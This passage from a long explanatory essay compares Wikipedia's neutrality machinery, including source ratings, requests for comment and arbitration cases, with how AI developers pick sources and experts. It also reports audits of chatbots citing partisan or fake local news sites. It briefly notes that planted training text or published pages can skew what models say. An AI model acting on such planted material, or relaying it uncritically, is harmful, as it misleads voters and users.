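Stray would use a survey to test whether an answer is neutral. Under his standard, maximum equal approval, as many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on each side. Respondents judge whether the answer fairly represents their view among others, not whether it is the answer they want.

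Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of one side and 40% of the other approve of a first answer, and that 60% of both sides approve of a second. Average approval is 60% for each:

(80 + 40) / 2 = 60 and (60 + 60) / 2 = 60

Both answers have the same average approval across the two sides, but the second is better by Stray's standard. A simple majority vote might favor the first. If the first side makes up 70% of the population, overall approval of the first answer is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68%, against 60% for the second. Developers who train on all raters' pooled preferences could therefore end up with the answer that suits the larger group. Bridging-based ranking applies an idea related to Stray's standard to votes.

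But requiring strictly equal approval can favor an answer that both sides like less. This would happen if the only alternative to the first answer were a bland one that 35% of each side approves. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. Under that version, the developer would compare each answer's lower figure, 40% against 35%, and keep the first answer. A company that adopted the standard would need to say which version it meant. It would also need to allow a margin for error, because with 200 people surveyed on each side and approval around 60%, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly 10 points.

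Stray presents his idea as a way to quantify NPOV. It best matches the older part of the policy, in which Wales and Sanger wanted text that all the parties could accept. It fits due weight less well, because Stray gives equal footing to every group significant enough to count, while Wikipedia gives each group space in proportion. Under his proposal, which groups count also depends on context. A model might ignore flat-Earth belief in most answers but include the best arguments for it when the user is a flat-earther, on the theory that those arguments will fail on their merits.

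Stray says choosing the groups may be the hardest part. Testing more than about three to five is impractical, and someone could plant text in the training data to make a view look more popular than it is. A side that knows how the survey is scored could also withhold approval until the answer moved its way. Even honest approval may be low on bitter disputes. Stray guesses that the best available answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might satisfy only 20% of each side, because partisans tend to see even careful, balanced reporting as hostile. He tried three model answers to that question and judged that the one with arguments on both sides was probably the right default, but he didn't survey anyone.

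### Approximations of neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that no answer is fully neutral and doubt that anyone could verify complete neutrality. Verifying it would require predicting an answer's effect on people, if neutrality is judged by consequences, or knowing what the developer had in mind, if it is judged by intent. Full neutrality may also be undesirable, since the quality of information can differ between viewpoints and equal treatment could force a model to rely on worse sources. The researchers instead propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, at the level of a single answer, a whole system, or the market.

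| Level | Approximation | What it means | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need |
| Answer | Avoidance | It offers something related | The chosen fact can carry a slant |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | The bias can still do harm |
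| System | Uniform neutrality | It treats all users alike | Answers fit individuals less well |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's leaning | Users hear their own views back |
| System | System transparency | The developer discloses the model's leanings | People who know of a bias can still absorb it |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users face contradictory answers |

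A developer can't satisfy all of these at once. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the model, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of details about the user. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory tested something close to this. A model can meet the condition perfectly and still give everyone the same slanted answer. Reflective neutrality asks for the opposite, different answers for different people, and OpenAI's rule against guessing a user's politics forbids it unless the user requests that perspective. A complaint that a model "isn't neutral" should therefore specify which kind of neutrality it lacks.

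Fisher and colleagues also checked which answer-level approximations four models used. On questions of political opinion, they wanted the models to present several views, and GPT-4o did so 99.3% of the time. On 48 statements based on the UN's declaration of human rights, they wanted a direct answer, which GPT-4o gave 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several perspectives on 68.8% of these statements and avoided the question on another 16.7%. Presenting several views can look fair on abortion, but here it created false balance on basic rights. The researchers chose the desired behaviour themselves, and GPT-4o did the labelling, with 75% agreement from human checkers on a small sample. The models are also old now. Even so, the test shows why a developer can't apply one approximation to every question.

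### Whether models can apply the rule

If models could apply NPOV reliably, a developer might paste the policy into a prompt and let a model judge challenges. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models apply one part of the policy, on biased wording. They used Wikipedia edits from 2004 to 2019 in which an editor had rewritten text for neutrality. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium labeled passages as biased or neutral, half of them originals and half rewrites.

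The best prompt reached 64% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and the average across models and prompts was 58%. Giving the models the text of Wikipedia's policy made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 labeled too many edits biased and Mistral-Medium too few. The models often reacted to a single strong word. For example, GPT-4 marked an edit as biased even though it only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

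These models were current in early 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so 64% is a poor guide to what a model can do today. The task is also hard for people. In an earlier study, crowdworkers picked out the biased word in a Wikipedia edit only 37% of the time. Each label reflects the judgement of the editor who made the change, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable disagreements.

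GPT-4 did better at rewriting biased text than the models did at detecting it. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. It added or removed about 14 words per edit, compared with about 4 for the editors. Some of the extra changes arguably improved neutrality. For example, where an article said that a herbal clinic "can treat" certain conditions, the human editor wrote "treats", which is less neutral. One of GPT-4's versions used "claims to treat", although Wikipedia's guidance warns that "claim" can suggest a statement isn't credible.

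Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed pairs of rewrites to 147 Americans without revealing who had written them. The participants picked GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time. GPT-4 had also fixed grammar and style, which may have swayed them. The result complicates the choice between Wikipedia's standard and Stray's, because ordinary readers may approve of text that experienced editors would reject.

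## Whose word counts: sources and experts

Due weight depends on reliable sources, so a ruling on which sources are reliable can settle a dispute before anyone argues about the sentence. An editor who persuades the others that a newspaper invents stories can remove every claim sourced to it without disproving any of them. AI companies make similar choices when they pick training text and search results, but outsiders see little of how they choose.

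### How Wikipedia rates its sources

Editors who disagree about a source can take it to the reliable sources noticeboard, a public discussion page. If disputes about the same source recur, someone may open a request for comment (RfC), which invites uninvolved editors to discuss it. An editor who took no part in the discussion, called the closer, then reads the arguments and states what consensus the participants reached.

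Since 2018, editors have recorded the outcomes in the perennial sources list. The list covered 356 web domains in September 2021, according to *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023). *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compares Wikipedia with xAI's AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, gives the number as 880.

| Rating | What it means for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
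| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it | The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Al Jazeera |
| No consensus | They decide case by case | National Review, Salon |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it, and never use it for claims about living people | The Daily Wire, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | They should almost never cite it | Daily Mail, Newsmax, Occupy Democrats |
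| Blacklisted | The software blocks links to it, usually because of spam | Natural News, The Points Guy |

Wikipedia deprecates sources mainly to save editors the time of repeating the same arguments, according to its deprecated sources page. Editors who try to cite a deprecated source may see a warning, and the software may undo the edit if it comes from a temporary account. They can still cite the source for uncontroversial facts about itself. But the boundaries are vague. An editor complained in Wikipedia's request for comment on deprecated sources that no guideline described what deprecation entailed.

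Wikipedia's perennial sources list isn't policy, and a notice at the top warns that consensus can change and that context matters a great deal. Editors have changed their minds about Fox News several times. In 2010 they found it politically biased but generally reliable, because a biased outlet can still get its facts right. In 2020 they withdrew that rating for politics and science, partly over its coverage of COVID-19, and by June 2024 they rated it generally unreliable on those two subjects. For the technology site CNET, the rating depends on the date of the article. Editors trust its work from before October 2020, but not from November 2022 onwards, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

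These rulings apply only to the English Wikipedia. The Persian edition, for example, relies heavily on Iranian state media.

### The Daily Mail, 2017

The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, was the first source that Wikipedia editors formally deprecated. Yet it had the largest online reach of any news website in the world, according to figures cited in The Wikipedian's *What's the Truth, What's the Use?*

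Wikipedia editors had argued about the Daily Mail since at least early 2015, and in January 2017 someone opened a formal request for comment. Supporters of a ban listed examples of bad reporting to show that the paper failed the main test in Wikipedia's guideline, a "reputation for fact-checking and accuracy". The editors who closed the discussion in February agreed. They concluded that the Mail had a reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism and "flat-out fabrication", and that editors should generally not cite it.

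Opponents of Wikipedia's ban on the Daily Mail said that the paper was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. They also thought it unfair to single out one bad source among many. BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source* reprints some of the replies from the editors who closed the discussion. They accepted that the paper might once have been more reliable, but expected this to matter very rarely and told others to use common sense. They said that other bad sources were outside the scope of the discussion and could be taken up separately.

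Editors did so, and new proposals usually borrow the wording of the Mail ruling. Editors have since deprecated The Sun, another British tabloid, and the left-wing site Occupy Democrats. They reaffirmed the Mail decision in 2018 and extended it in 2020 to The Mail on Sunday, the Mail's sister paper.

The Times of London made the more serious accusation, in an editorial quoted by Press Gazette, that the editors seemed motivated less by accuracy than by dislike of the Mail's opinions. Some of them may well have disliked those opinions. But the editors who closed the discussion gave the Mail's fabrication as their reason, and the discussion is public, so a critic can check whether the examples support it.

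### The Anti-Defamation League, 2024

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and publishes data on it. On April 7, 2024, a Wikipedia editor called Loki asked for a new ruling on the ADL's reliability at the site's reliable sources noticeboard. Loki split the question into separate requests for comment because they might have different outcomes. One covered the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, one antisemitism and one the ADL's database of hate symbols. About 120 editors took part over two months.

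The Washington Times (2024) reported Loki's argument that the ADL often acted as a pro-Israel lobby and that this could affect its accuracy. Other critics pointed out that the ADL had begun to count some pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents. Some editors defended the ADL in every context.

Part of the dispute was over when opposition to Israel or Zionism is antisemitic. Someone who accepts the ADL's definition of antisemitism won't see its count of incidents as an error. If the count had been the only complaint, the editors would have been punishing a source for the side it took in a disagreement about values. But the administrator who assessed the discussion also found substantial evidence that the ADL had published misinformation about the conflict and not retracted it.

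In June 2024 the ADL became "generally unreliable" on the conflict, including on whether pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that an overwhelming majority had also voted to call it unreliable on antisemitism, and expected a formal ruling. The closers eventually gave a milder ruling. They found the ADL roughly reliable on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism weren't involved, and they accepted its hate symbols database for simple facts but not for a symbol's history.

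JTA also wrote that the ADL now stood alongside Newsmax and Occupy Democrats. All three are on the same list, but editors have deprecated the other two, a harsher rating than the ADL received. The decision still damaged Wikipedia's reputation. Goldman's *Wikipedia now labels the top Jewish civil rights group* called it a stunning rebuke to a leading authority on anti-Jewish hate. More than 40 Jewish organisations objected, and the ADL called the ruling part of a campaign to delegitimise it. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it doesn't intervene in such decisions.

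There is some evidence of organised voting. Jewish Insider's *Inside the war over Israel at Wikipedia* (2024) reports that members of a pro-Palestinian chat group devoted to editing Wikipedia celebrated the result, and that one thanked the others for working hard on it. That suggests some members took part, but not that they changed the outcome.

The ADL has since turned its attention to Wikipedia's editors, complaining in *Damage Done* (2026) that the site leaves the work of banned editors unreviewed. The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS* (2026) gives the main figure, that 91% of one banned editor's changes were still in place. That figure covers only one editor, and a change can survive because it was accurate. Tech for Palestine, in *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), accuses the ADL of running a pressure campaign against the Wikimedia Foundation.

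### Do source rulings change an article's slant?

The answer is probably yes, but nobody seems to have measured the effect directly. A direct test would compare the change in slant of sentences that cited the Daily Mail before 2017 with the change in similar sentences that cited other papers.

The closest evidence is Steinsson's history of how Wikipedia's articles changed. According to the summary in The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023), ranking sources gave an advantage to editors who opposed fringe views, and the Daily Mail ban was a milestone. An editor whose only source is deprecated has nothing to cite, however sound the claim. But editors on the losing side were leaving during the same years, so we can't tell from this history how much of the change came from the rulings on sources.

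Conservatives object that Wikipedia's list of source ratings bans conservative media, and Sanger wants Wikipedia to abolish the list. The Wikipedian's *The Right's War on Wikipedia* concedes that the complaint that the ratings lean left "isn't entirely baseless", but faults the critics for never asking why they do. It implies that the reason is that the right-leaning outlets in question get more wrong.

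Reliability may not be the whole explanation. *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022) found a moderate but systematic liberal lean in the news sources that Wikipedia articles cite, and no clear relationship between a source's lean and its reliability. Conservative sources included both very reliable and very unreliable ones. The ratings came from outside organisations with their own biases, and the researchers didn't look at how articles used each source, even though an article may cite a newspaper only to criticise it.

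Even a badly biased list would have a limited effect. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), only 23% of English articles cite any source on it. *What did Elon change?* reports that sources rated generally reliable make up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and blacklisted sources 0.04%. It also found at least one blacklisted source in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles, nine times the share on Wikipedia. The list probably matters most for political topics, where people rely on news and argue over individual sentences.

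### Encyclopedias that put experts in charge

An alternative to ranking sources is to let qualified people decide. Nupedia, which Sanger ran for Wales from 2000, sought editors with doctorates and put every article through a seven-step review. It finished about two dozen articles before closing in 2003.

Sanger tried again with Citizendium, which opened to the public in 2007. Anyone could write under their real name, but recognised experts settled disputes over content and approved finished versions. By 2011 it had roughly 16,000 articles, and experts had approved about 150 of them. Expert authority may not have caused its failure, since Wikipedia already had the readers and volunteers by then. Citizendium also had trouble deciding who was an expert. Critics complained that its article on homeopathy, which a homeopath had helped to write, was too favourable to the practice.

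Wikipedia gives credentials no formal weight, so a chemistry professor who edits the article on benzene has to cite sources like everyone else. One reason is that most editors use pseudonyms, so nobody can check their credentials. In 2007 a prominent editor called Essjay, who had presented himself as a tenured professor of theology, turned out to be a 24-year-old with no such post. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, suggested verifying credentials, but other editors rejected the idea.

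### Timothy Messer-Kruse and the Haymarket trial

In May 1886 someone threw a bomb at police during a labour rally in Haymarket Square, Chicago. A jury convicted eight anarchists, and the state hanged four of them. Many historians regard the trial as a travesty, and Wikipedia's article used to say that the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bombing.

Timothy Messer-Kruse, a historian at Bowling Green State University, had read the trial records and knew this was wrong. The court had heard 118 witnesses over several weeks. Some described meetings to plan attacks, and chemists testified that metal from a bomb found in a defendant's home resembled a fragment taken from a dead policeman. Messer-Kruse deleted the claim in 2009, and another editor restored it within minutes.

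Messer-Kruse described what followed in *The "Undue Weight" of Truth on Wikipedia*, a 2012 essay in The Chronicle of Higher Education. Editors told him that trial records were primary sources and that he needed published scholarship. When he cited his own peer-reviewed work, they told him that it was a minority view and that Wikipedia had to reflect the majority. One explained that if every historian but one said the sky was green in 1888, the article would have to report that most historians said it was green. Messer-Kruse waited until his book on the trial came out in 2011 to try again, but an editor reverted him again. Other editors revised the article after his essay drew wide attention.

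The editors had a point about due weight. Messer-Kruse's broader argument, that the trial was fair by the standards of its day, was new, and other historians disputed it. If Wikipedia accepted every scholar's own claim to have overturned a field, it would also have to accept that claim from cranks. Messer-Kruse was wrong to delete the majority view, but the policy allowed the article to describe his view and attribute it to him, so the editors were wrong to leave it out. The disputed sentence was also a factual claim that anyone could check against the transcript, which showed that the prosecution had presented evidence, however weak.

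Under Wikipedia's due weight policy, editors treat a correct new finding like a mistaken one until other scholars take it up. That can take years, and the article stays wrong in the meantime. Messer-Kruse had a book, a university post and access to a national publication, and he still needed about three years. A language model probably has a worse version of this problem, because its training text includes a century of books and web pages that repeat the old account and only a few that correct it. A model with web access could at least read the transcript, which Wikipedia's editors weren't supposed to rely on.

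### Which sources count for a model

A developer rates sources whenever it decides what to train on, even if it never draws up a list. In 2020, OpenAI published the mix of training data for GPT-3. Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the available text but 3% of the text used in training, so the model trained on it about three times. Another 22% came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, which means those users were choosing sources for a language model without knowing it. Developers now publish much less about their training data.

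When a model searches the web, the ranking of the results and any list of blocked sites work much like Wikipedia's ratings. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) examined 366,087 citations in AI answers and found that 9% led to news outlets, so rating newspapers would leave most citations unrated.

The choice of material can matter more than how the model reasons about it. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models needed selected background material to check political claims reliably, even when they could reason at length and search the web. Newer models may need less of this material, but whoever selects it still strongly influences the verdict.

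### NewsGuard's audit and the 2026 election

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots before the 2026 US midterm elections. Its analysts chose 12 partisan sites that pose as local newspapers, six on each side, and asked about candidates and issues the sites had covered. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results, which the analysts published in Politico Magazine in September. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and 7.7% cited no other sources in the response itself. Only one answer mentioned that one of these sites was partisan.

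ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2%. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, those rates correspond to 17 and 7 answers out of 24. Copilot (54.2%) and Claude (50%) would then differ by one answer, so the order in the middle means little. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%, but the analysts note that the left-leaning sites publish far more often.

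NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that the company sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Pew Research Center notes that it is also launching a chatbot that uses only sources it has rated reliable. The choice of questions matters more, because every question was about something the partisan sites had covered, so 48.2% is not an estimate of how often voters see such sites.

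Two news organisations found the same weakness with different sites. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a Washington Post test of chatbots' use of the Ballot Brief, an AI-built voter guide controlled by one man. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established non-profit guides, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of testing.

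NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes the Kalamazoo Beacon, part of a network of sites promoting Democrats. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate, and ChatGPT cited it when ranking that candidate's plan as the most detailed. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited at least one site from the network in 19 answers, about half of NPR's test. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a developer can apparently do something about the problem.

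Search engines have similar faults. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than search engines and cited state-controlled media about as often as search results linked to it. Questions about local elections may be harder because few independent reporters cover these races, and a partisan page may be the only detailed source.

On Wikipedia, anyone who thought the Kalamazoo Beacon was a fake newspaper could say so on the noticeboard, and other editors would have to answer the evidence. People who object to a chatbot's sources have no such forum, but they can publish more material. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots knew little about him, so he put a question-and-answer page on his campaign website. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them*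 (2026) reports that the chatbots then picked up his policy goals. Lloyd used this method to describe himself, but it also works for people who run fake newspapers.

### Experts whom the developers choose

AI companies consult specialists, and on some subjects give them more authority than Wikipedia would. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians had helped change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. They wrote ideal answers and rated the safety of responses. They also reviewed more than 1,800 responses on serious mental health topics, and judged that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o.

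The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of their ratings, so the choice of panel can affect the result. Addiction specialists, for example, disagree about whether a heavy drinker should always aim for abstinence. A panel drawn mostly from one side could make that side's advice the default for everyone, and users would have no way of knowing that the field was divided.

In January 2026, Anthropic said it had also asked external experts for feedback on Claude's constitution, and that it would probably consult people in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions.

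In both cases the company picks the experts and decides what to do with their advice. OpenAI's announcement described no procedure for a psychiatrist outside the group to contest one of the model answers, which leaves her with the same feedback channels as any other user. Messer-Kruse lost his argument on Wikipedia at first, but he could see who had reverted his edits and which rule they relied on.

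## How Wikipedia settles a dispute, from talk page to binding ruling

An editor who loses an argument on a talk page, as Messer-Kruse did, can take it to larger groups of people who weren't involved. An elected committee at the top makes rulings that bind everyone, but it rules only on how editors behave and leaves the text of articles to the editors.

### From a revert to an outside opinion

Suppose an article on a city's minimum wage states that the last increase "destroyed 5,000 jobs" and cites one study. An editor called Ruth knows of two other studies that found no losses, so she rewrites the sentence to cover all three. Another editor, Colin, reverts her change. They can go back and forth only briefly, because a rule from 2004 bars each of them from reverting an article more than three times in 24 hours.

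They move to the talk page. Under Wikipedia's guidance on consensus, the quality of an argument matters more than how many people hold the view, and "I just don't like it" usually doesn't count. Ruth can also tag the sentence, which warns readers that editors dispute its neutrality. Chatbot users get no such warning when other people have challenged an answer.

If the two editors are still stuck, they can ask for a third opinion. An uninvolved volunteer reads the discussion and offers a view, which neither has to accept. Third opinions are only for disputes between two editors. When more people are involved, they can go to the dispute resolution noticeboard, where a volunteer moderates. The editors first have to prove that they have discussed the matter recently and at length on the talk page, according to *I Beg to Differ* (2021), a study of disagreements on Wikipedia.

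The noticeboard moderates few of the disputes it receives. Of 2,520 cases up to mid-2020, 2,134 (85%) closed without a result, many because the editors hadn't tried the earlier steps. Of the 386 that reached a result, 237 (61%) succeeded. A more formal Mediation Committee shut down in 2018 for lack of activity.

### Requests for comment

Ruth can also open a request for comment (RfC), which asks the wider community for input. Most of what is known about how RfCs work comes from Jane Im, Amy Zhang, Christopher Schilling and David Karger, who collected 7,316 of them from the English Wikipedia between 2011 and 2017. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (2019), gives a full account of the study.

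To start an RfC, Ruth writes a short, neutral question, such as "Should the article state the job losses as a fact?", and adds a tag to it. A bot lists the question by subject and invites some of the editors who have volunteered for such requests (2,360 at the time of the study). The invitations bring in outsiders, as on average 56.5% of the participants had never edited that talk page before. The discussion runs for 30 days by default.

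Any uninvolved editor can then close the discussion, though in practice closers are usually very experienced. Under Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, they weigh each argument by its strength and by how well it fits existing policy. The number of people on each side matters but doesn't decide the outcome.

Suppose 14 people want to keep Colin's sentence and 6 want Ruth's. Nine of Colin's supporters write only that everyone knows minimum wages reduce employment. The other five defend the study he cites. Ruth's six supporters point to the two studies that contradict it, and to the rule that editors attribute a claim when good sources conflict. If the closer disregards the nine unsupported opinions, five people remain against six, and policy supports the six. The closer could reasonably find a consensus for Ruth's version, even though 70% of the participants opposed it. A more cautious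 closer might find no consensus, in which case the article normally stays as it was before the dispute.

Larry Sanger objects to this procedure in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*. He argues that a closer picks a winning view instead of looking for a compromise that represents all the competing views. That fairly describes many closures, especially on yes-or-no questions. But an RfC can also end with a decision that the article should describe both positions, as it would in Ruth's case. A simple vote would have been worse for her, and it would favor whoever recruited the most supporters.

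Closers don't entirely agree on how much the vote count should matter. In interviews with ten of the most frequent closers, six said that RfCs are not votes, while two said the majority still matters. This disagreement may seldom affect the result, because most yes-or-no polls in the dataset were lopsided. Im and colleagues did not measure how often closers overruled a majority.

Wikipedia forbids canvassing, which means recruiting people to sway a discussion, because a large turnout can look like consensus even to a closer who doesn't count votes. Wikipedia banned Sanger for canvassing in 2026. He had proposed a group of editors to promote intellectual diversity on the site, and 404 Media reports that he invited his 91,000 followers on X to influence the discussion about it.

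People who think a closer got it wrong can complain on the closer's talk page or ask for a review on the administrators' noticeboard. A list kept mainly by two editors, which may be incomplete, contains 80 such reviews between 2011 and mid-2017, covering only about 1% of RfCs. Of these closures, 40% survived and 25% were withdrawn, overturned or reopened. The losing side can also start a new RfC, since consensus can change, but other editors frown on doing so soon after the last one.

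### Why a third of RfCs go stale

Im and colleagues could establish the outcome of 7,087 RfCs:

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formally closed, with a written summary | 4,086 | 57.65% |
| Informally ended, for example because the person who asked withdrew the question | 672 | 9.48% |
| Stale: discussion stopped and nobody closed it | 2,329 | 32.86% |

The researchers read a random sample of 40 unclosed RfCs to find out what had gone wrong. In 22, a participant's comment about the discussion itself suggested a reason. Fourteen of these comments were about the person who started the RfC, who might have asked a vague question or worded it to favour one side. Four complained about bickering. In the last four, the answer was obvious enough that nobody saw a need for a formal closure, so some unclosed RfCs probably did settle the dispute.

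Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/FAQ* tells editors that a biased question seldom sways anyone and is no reason to stop the discussion. Even if participants aren't swayed, a badly framed question can leave the editor who closes the discussion with nothing clear to decide.

Six of the ten closers also said they left an RfC alone when the discussion was too complicated to make sense of, and six when they didn't know enough about the subject. Some avoided angry disputes because the losers would pursue them afterwards. One said of the worst cases, "That needs one of Wikipedia's big names to close." Another had closed a fight between two factions in line with policy, and people later held the decision against them when they applied for a position on the site.

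Im and colleagues also trained models to predict which RfCs would go stale, using 61 features of the discussion, the participants and the page. The best model was right 75.3% of the time, a modest improvement on the 67.2% achieved by always guessing that an RfC would close. Going by the published figures, in every 100 RfCs the model would correctly flag about 17 of the 33 that go stale and wrongly flag about 9 of the 67 that close. Accuracy was already above 70% a week after an RfC began. RfCs with more experienced participants were more likely to close, and those with long chains of replies were less likely to.

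Zhang told MIT News in *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* that closing is hard work and too few people want to do it. An AI company could avoid the shortage by paying people to close challenges to its model specification. But those closers would work for one of the parties to the dispute, whereas Wikipedia's closers are supposed to have no stake in it.

### Whether arguing improves the articles

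A procedure could settle every dispute and still produce slanted articles. Two studies bear on whether Wikipedia's arguments make its articles better.

Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues examined more than 200,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science for *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019). They inferred each editor's politics from how much that editor contributed to conservative and to liberal articles, and checked this measure with a survey of editors. Articles written by a balanced mix of left- and right-leaning editors rated higher on Wikipedia's quality scale than those written by like-minded editors or by moderates. The effect was strongest for political articles. Mixed teams also had longer debates on the talk pages and cited Wikipedia's policies more.

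This is a correlation, and part of it may arise because good articles attract editors from both sides. The quality scale also measures things like coverage and sourcing more than neutrality. Still, the study suggests that strong political views needn't ruin an article if people on both sides stay and argue under shared rules, though this doesn't help where one side has left.

Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu measured slant more directly in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018). They matched 3,918 pairs of articles on US politics from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica, which experts write and edit. They searched the articles for phrases that members of one party in Congress use much more than members of the other, such as "death tax", which Republicans use for what Democrats call the "estate tax".

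Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats than Britannica's and were more biased overall. But they were also much longer, and the difference in bias almost disappeared when the researchers measured it per word. The gap was smaller for articles with more revisions. Counting phrases is a crude method, because an article can use both parties' vocabulary and still leave out one side's best argument. It also can't show whether Britannica was neutral.

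If revision does reduce slant, it mainly helps articles that many people care about. The same would probably be true of a model specification, where a rule on abortion would attract far more challenges than one on an obscure border dispute.

### The Arbitration Committee

Some editors keep fighting no matter what an RfC concludes. Jimmy Wales created the Arbitration Committee in December 2003 to deal with them, giving it a power he had held himself. Editors of the English Wikipedia choose its members in annual elections, and it had 15 members in October 2025. It hears evidence in public, or in private in some cases, and then votes on each finding and penalty. It can ban someone from the site or from a subject, take away an administrator's powers, and set special rules for a whole subject area.

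The committee generally refuses to decide what an article should state. *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder* (2009), a statistical study of the committee's decisions by David Hoffman and Salil Mehra, found that it mostly ruled on editors' conduct. The refusal makes sense because a small panel of volunteers can't be expert in everything, and if it ruled on facts, it would become an editorial board, which Wikipedia has never had.

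The line between conduct and content isn't always clear. For example, the committee treats misrepresenting a source as misconduct, but someone has to read the source and judge what it supports to establish that this happened. Penalties can also change an article indirectly by removing the people who were defending one version.

For subjects that keep causing trouble, such as abortion and American politics, the committee uses rules called contentious topics procedures. These let a single administrator ban an editor from the subject or restrict editing of a page without waiting for a community discussion or a new case.

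### Five cases on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict

The committee has heard five cases on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, in 2008, 2009, 2015, 2019 and 2025. The 2009 case shows how it avoids ruling on content. Editors had been fighting over whether to write "West Bank" or "Judea and Samaria", the name the Israeli government uses. The committee penalised several of them but didn't choose a name. It told the community to work out a guideline instead.

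The rules became stricter over time. Since the 2015 case, people have needed 500 edits and an account at least 30 days old to edit articles on the conflict. They may revert an article only once in 24 hours, instead of three times. By 2019 the rules had become hard to follow even for editors who wanted to obey them, and the Arbitration Committee's *Palestine-Israel articles 4/Proposed decision* (2019) includes a proposed finding about the confusion.

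The experience threshold makes it harder for banned editors to return under new names and for outside groups to send in supporters. It also shuts out nearly all newcomers. The World Jewish Congress complained in 2024 that the threshold keeps many Israelis from editing articles on subjects they know well, and the same must be true of many Palestinians. Determined people can get around it by making 500 trivial changes elsewhere. In December 2024 the committee banned two pro-Palestinian editors indefinitely and restricted three others for canvassing. It also accused editors in the group of encouraging people to game the threshold.

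The fifth case ran at about the same time. Editors submitted extensive evidence, including an analysis of 12 long threads about the Zionism article from June to October 2024. *Palestine-Israel articles 5* (Bri, 2024), a report for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, calls the threads tortuous. In January 2025 the committee banned eight editors from the Palestine-Israel topic, six widely seen as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israeli. Their offences included insults, misrepresenting sources, repeatedly overriding other people's changes, and closing debates on their own authority to lock in a result. The bans were not a judgement on content, according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*.

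The committee also created a "balanced editing restriction", which administrators can impose on people who edit about little besides the conflict. Someone under this restriction may make no more than a third of their edits in any 30 days on the conflict (Bri, 2025, *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*). The arbitrators voted 8–6 against banning one editor from the whole site and gave that person a suspended ban instead.

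These penalties left the banned editors' past work in place, which is the ADL's main complaint. Israel National News' *ADL* (2026) reports that the group has identified 19 accounts still shaping how articles describe Israel, Hamas and the attacks of October 7, 2023. The ADL is right that a ban doesn't correct an article. But the committee would have to rule on content to correct articles itself, and other editors can challenge any sentence that remains. An account also doesn't break a rule just by influencing an article's wording.

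Critics on the other side think the committee is under pressure to punish pro-Palestinian editors. Tech for Palestine, an advocacy coalition whose supporters have organised to edit Wikipedia, alleges in its 2026 report that the ADL, the Heritage Foundation and others use surveillance to intimidate editors and pressure the committee. The report's diagram of these relationships mixes documented links with plans and inferred effects. The 2025 bans fell mostly on pro-Palestinian editors, but that alone doesn't prove bias, since the two sides may have broken the rules at different rates.

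### The "Gaza genocide" article

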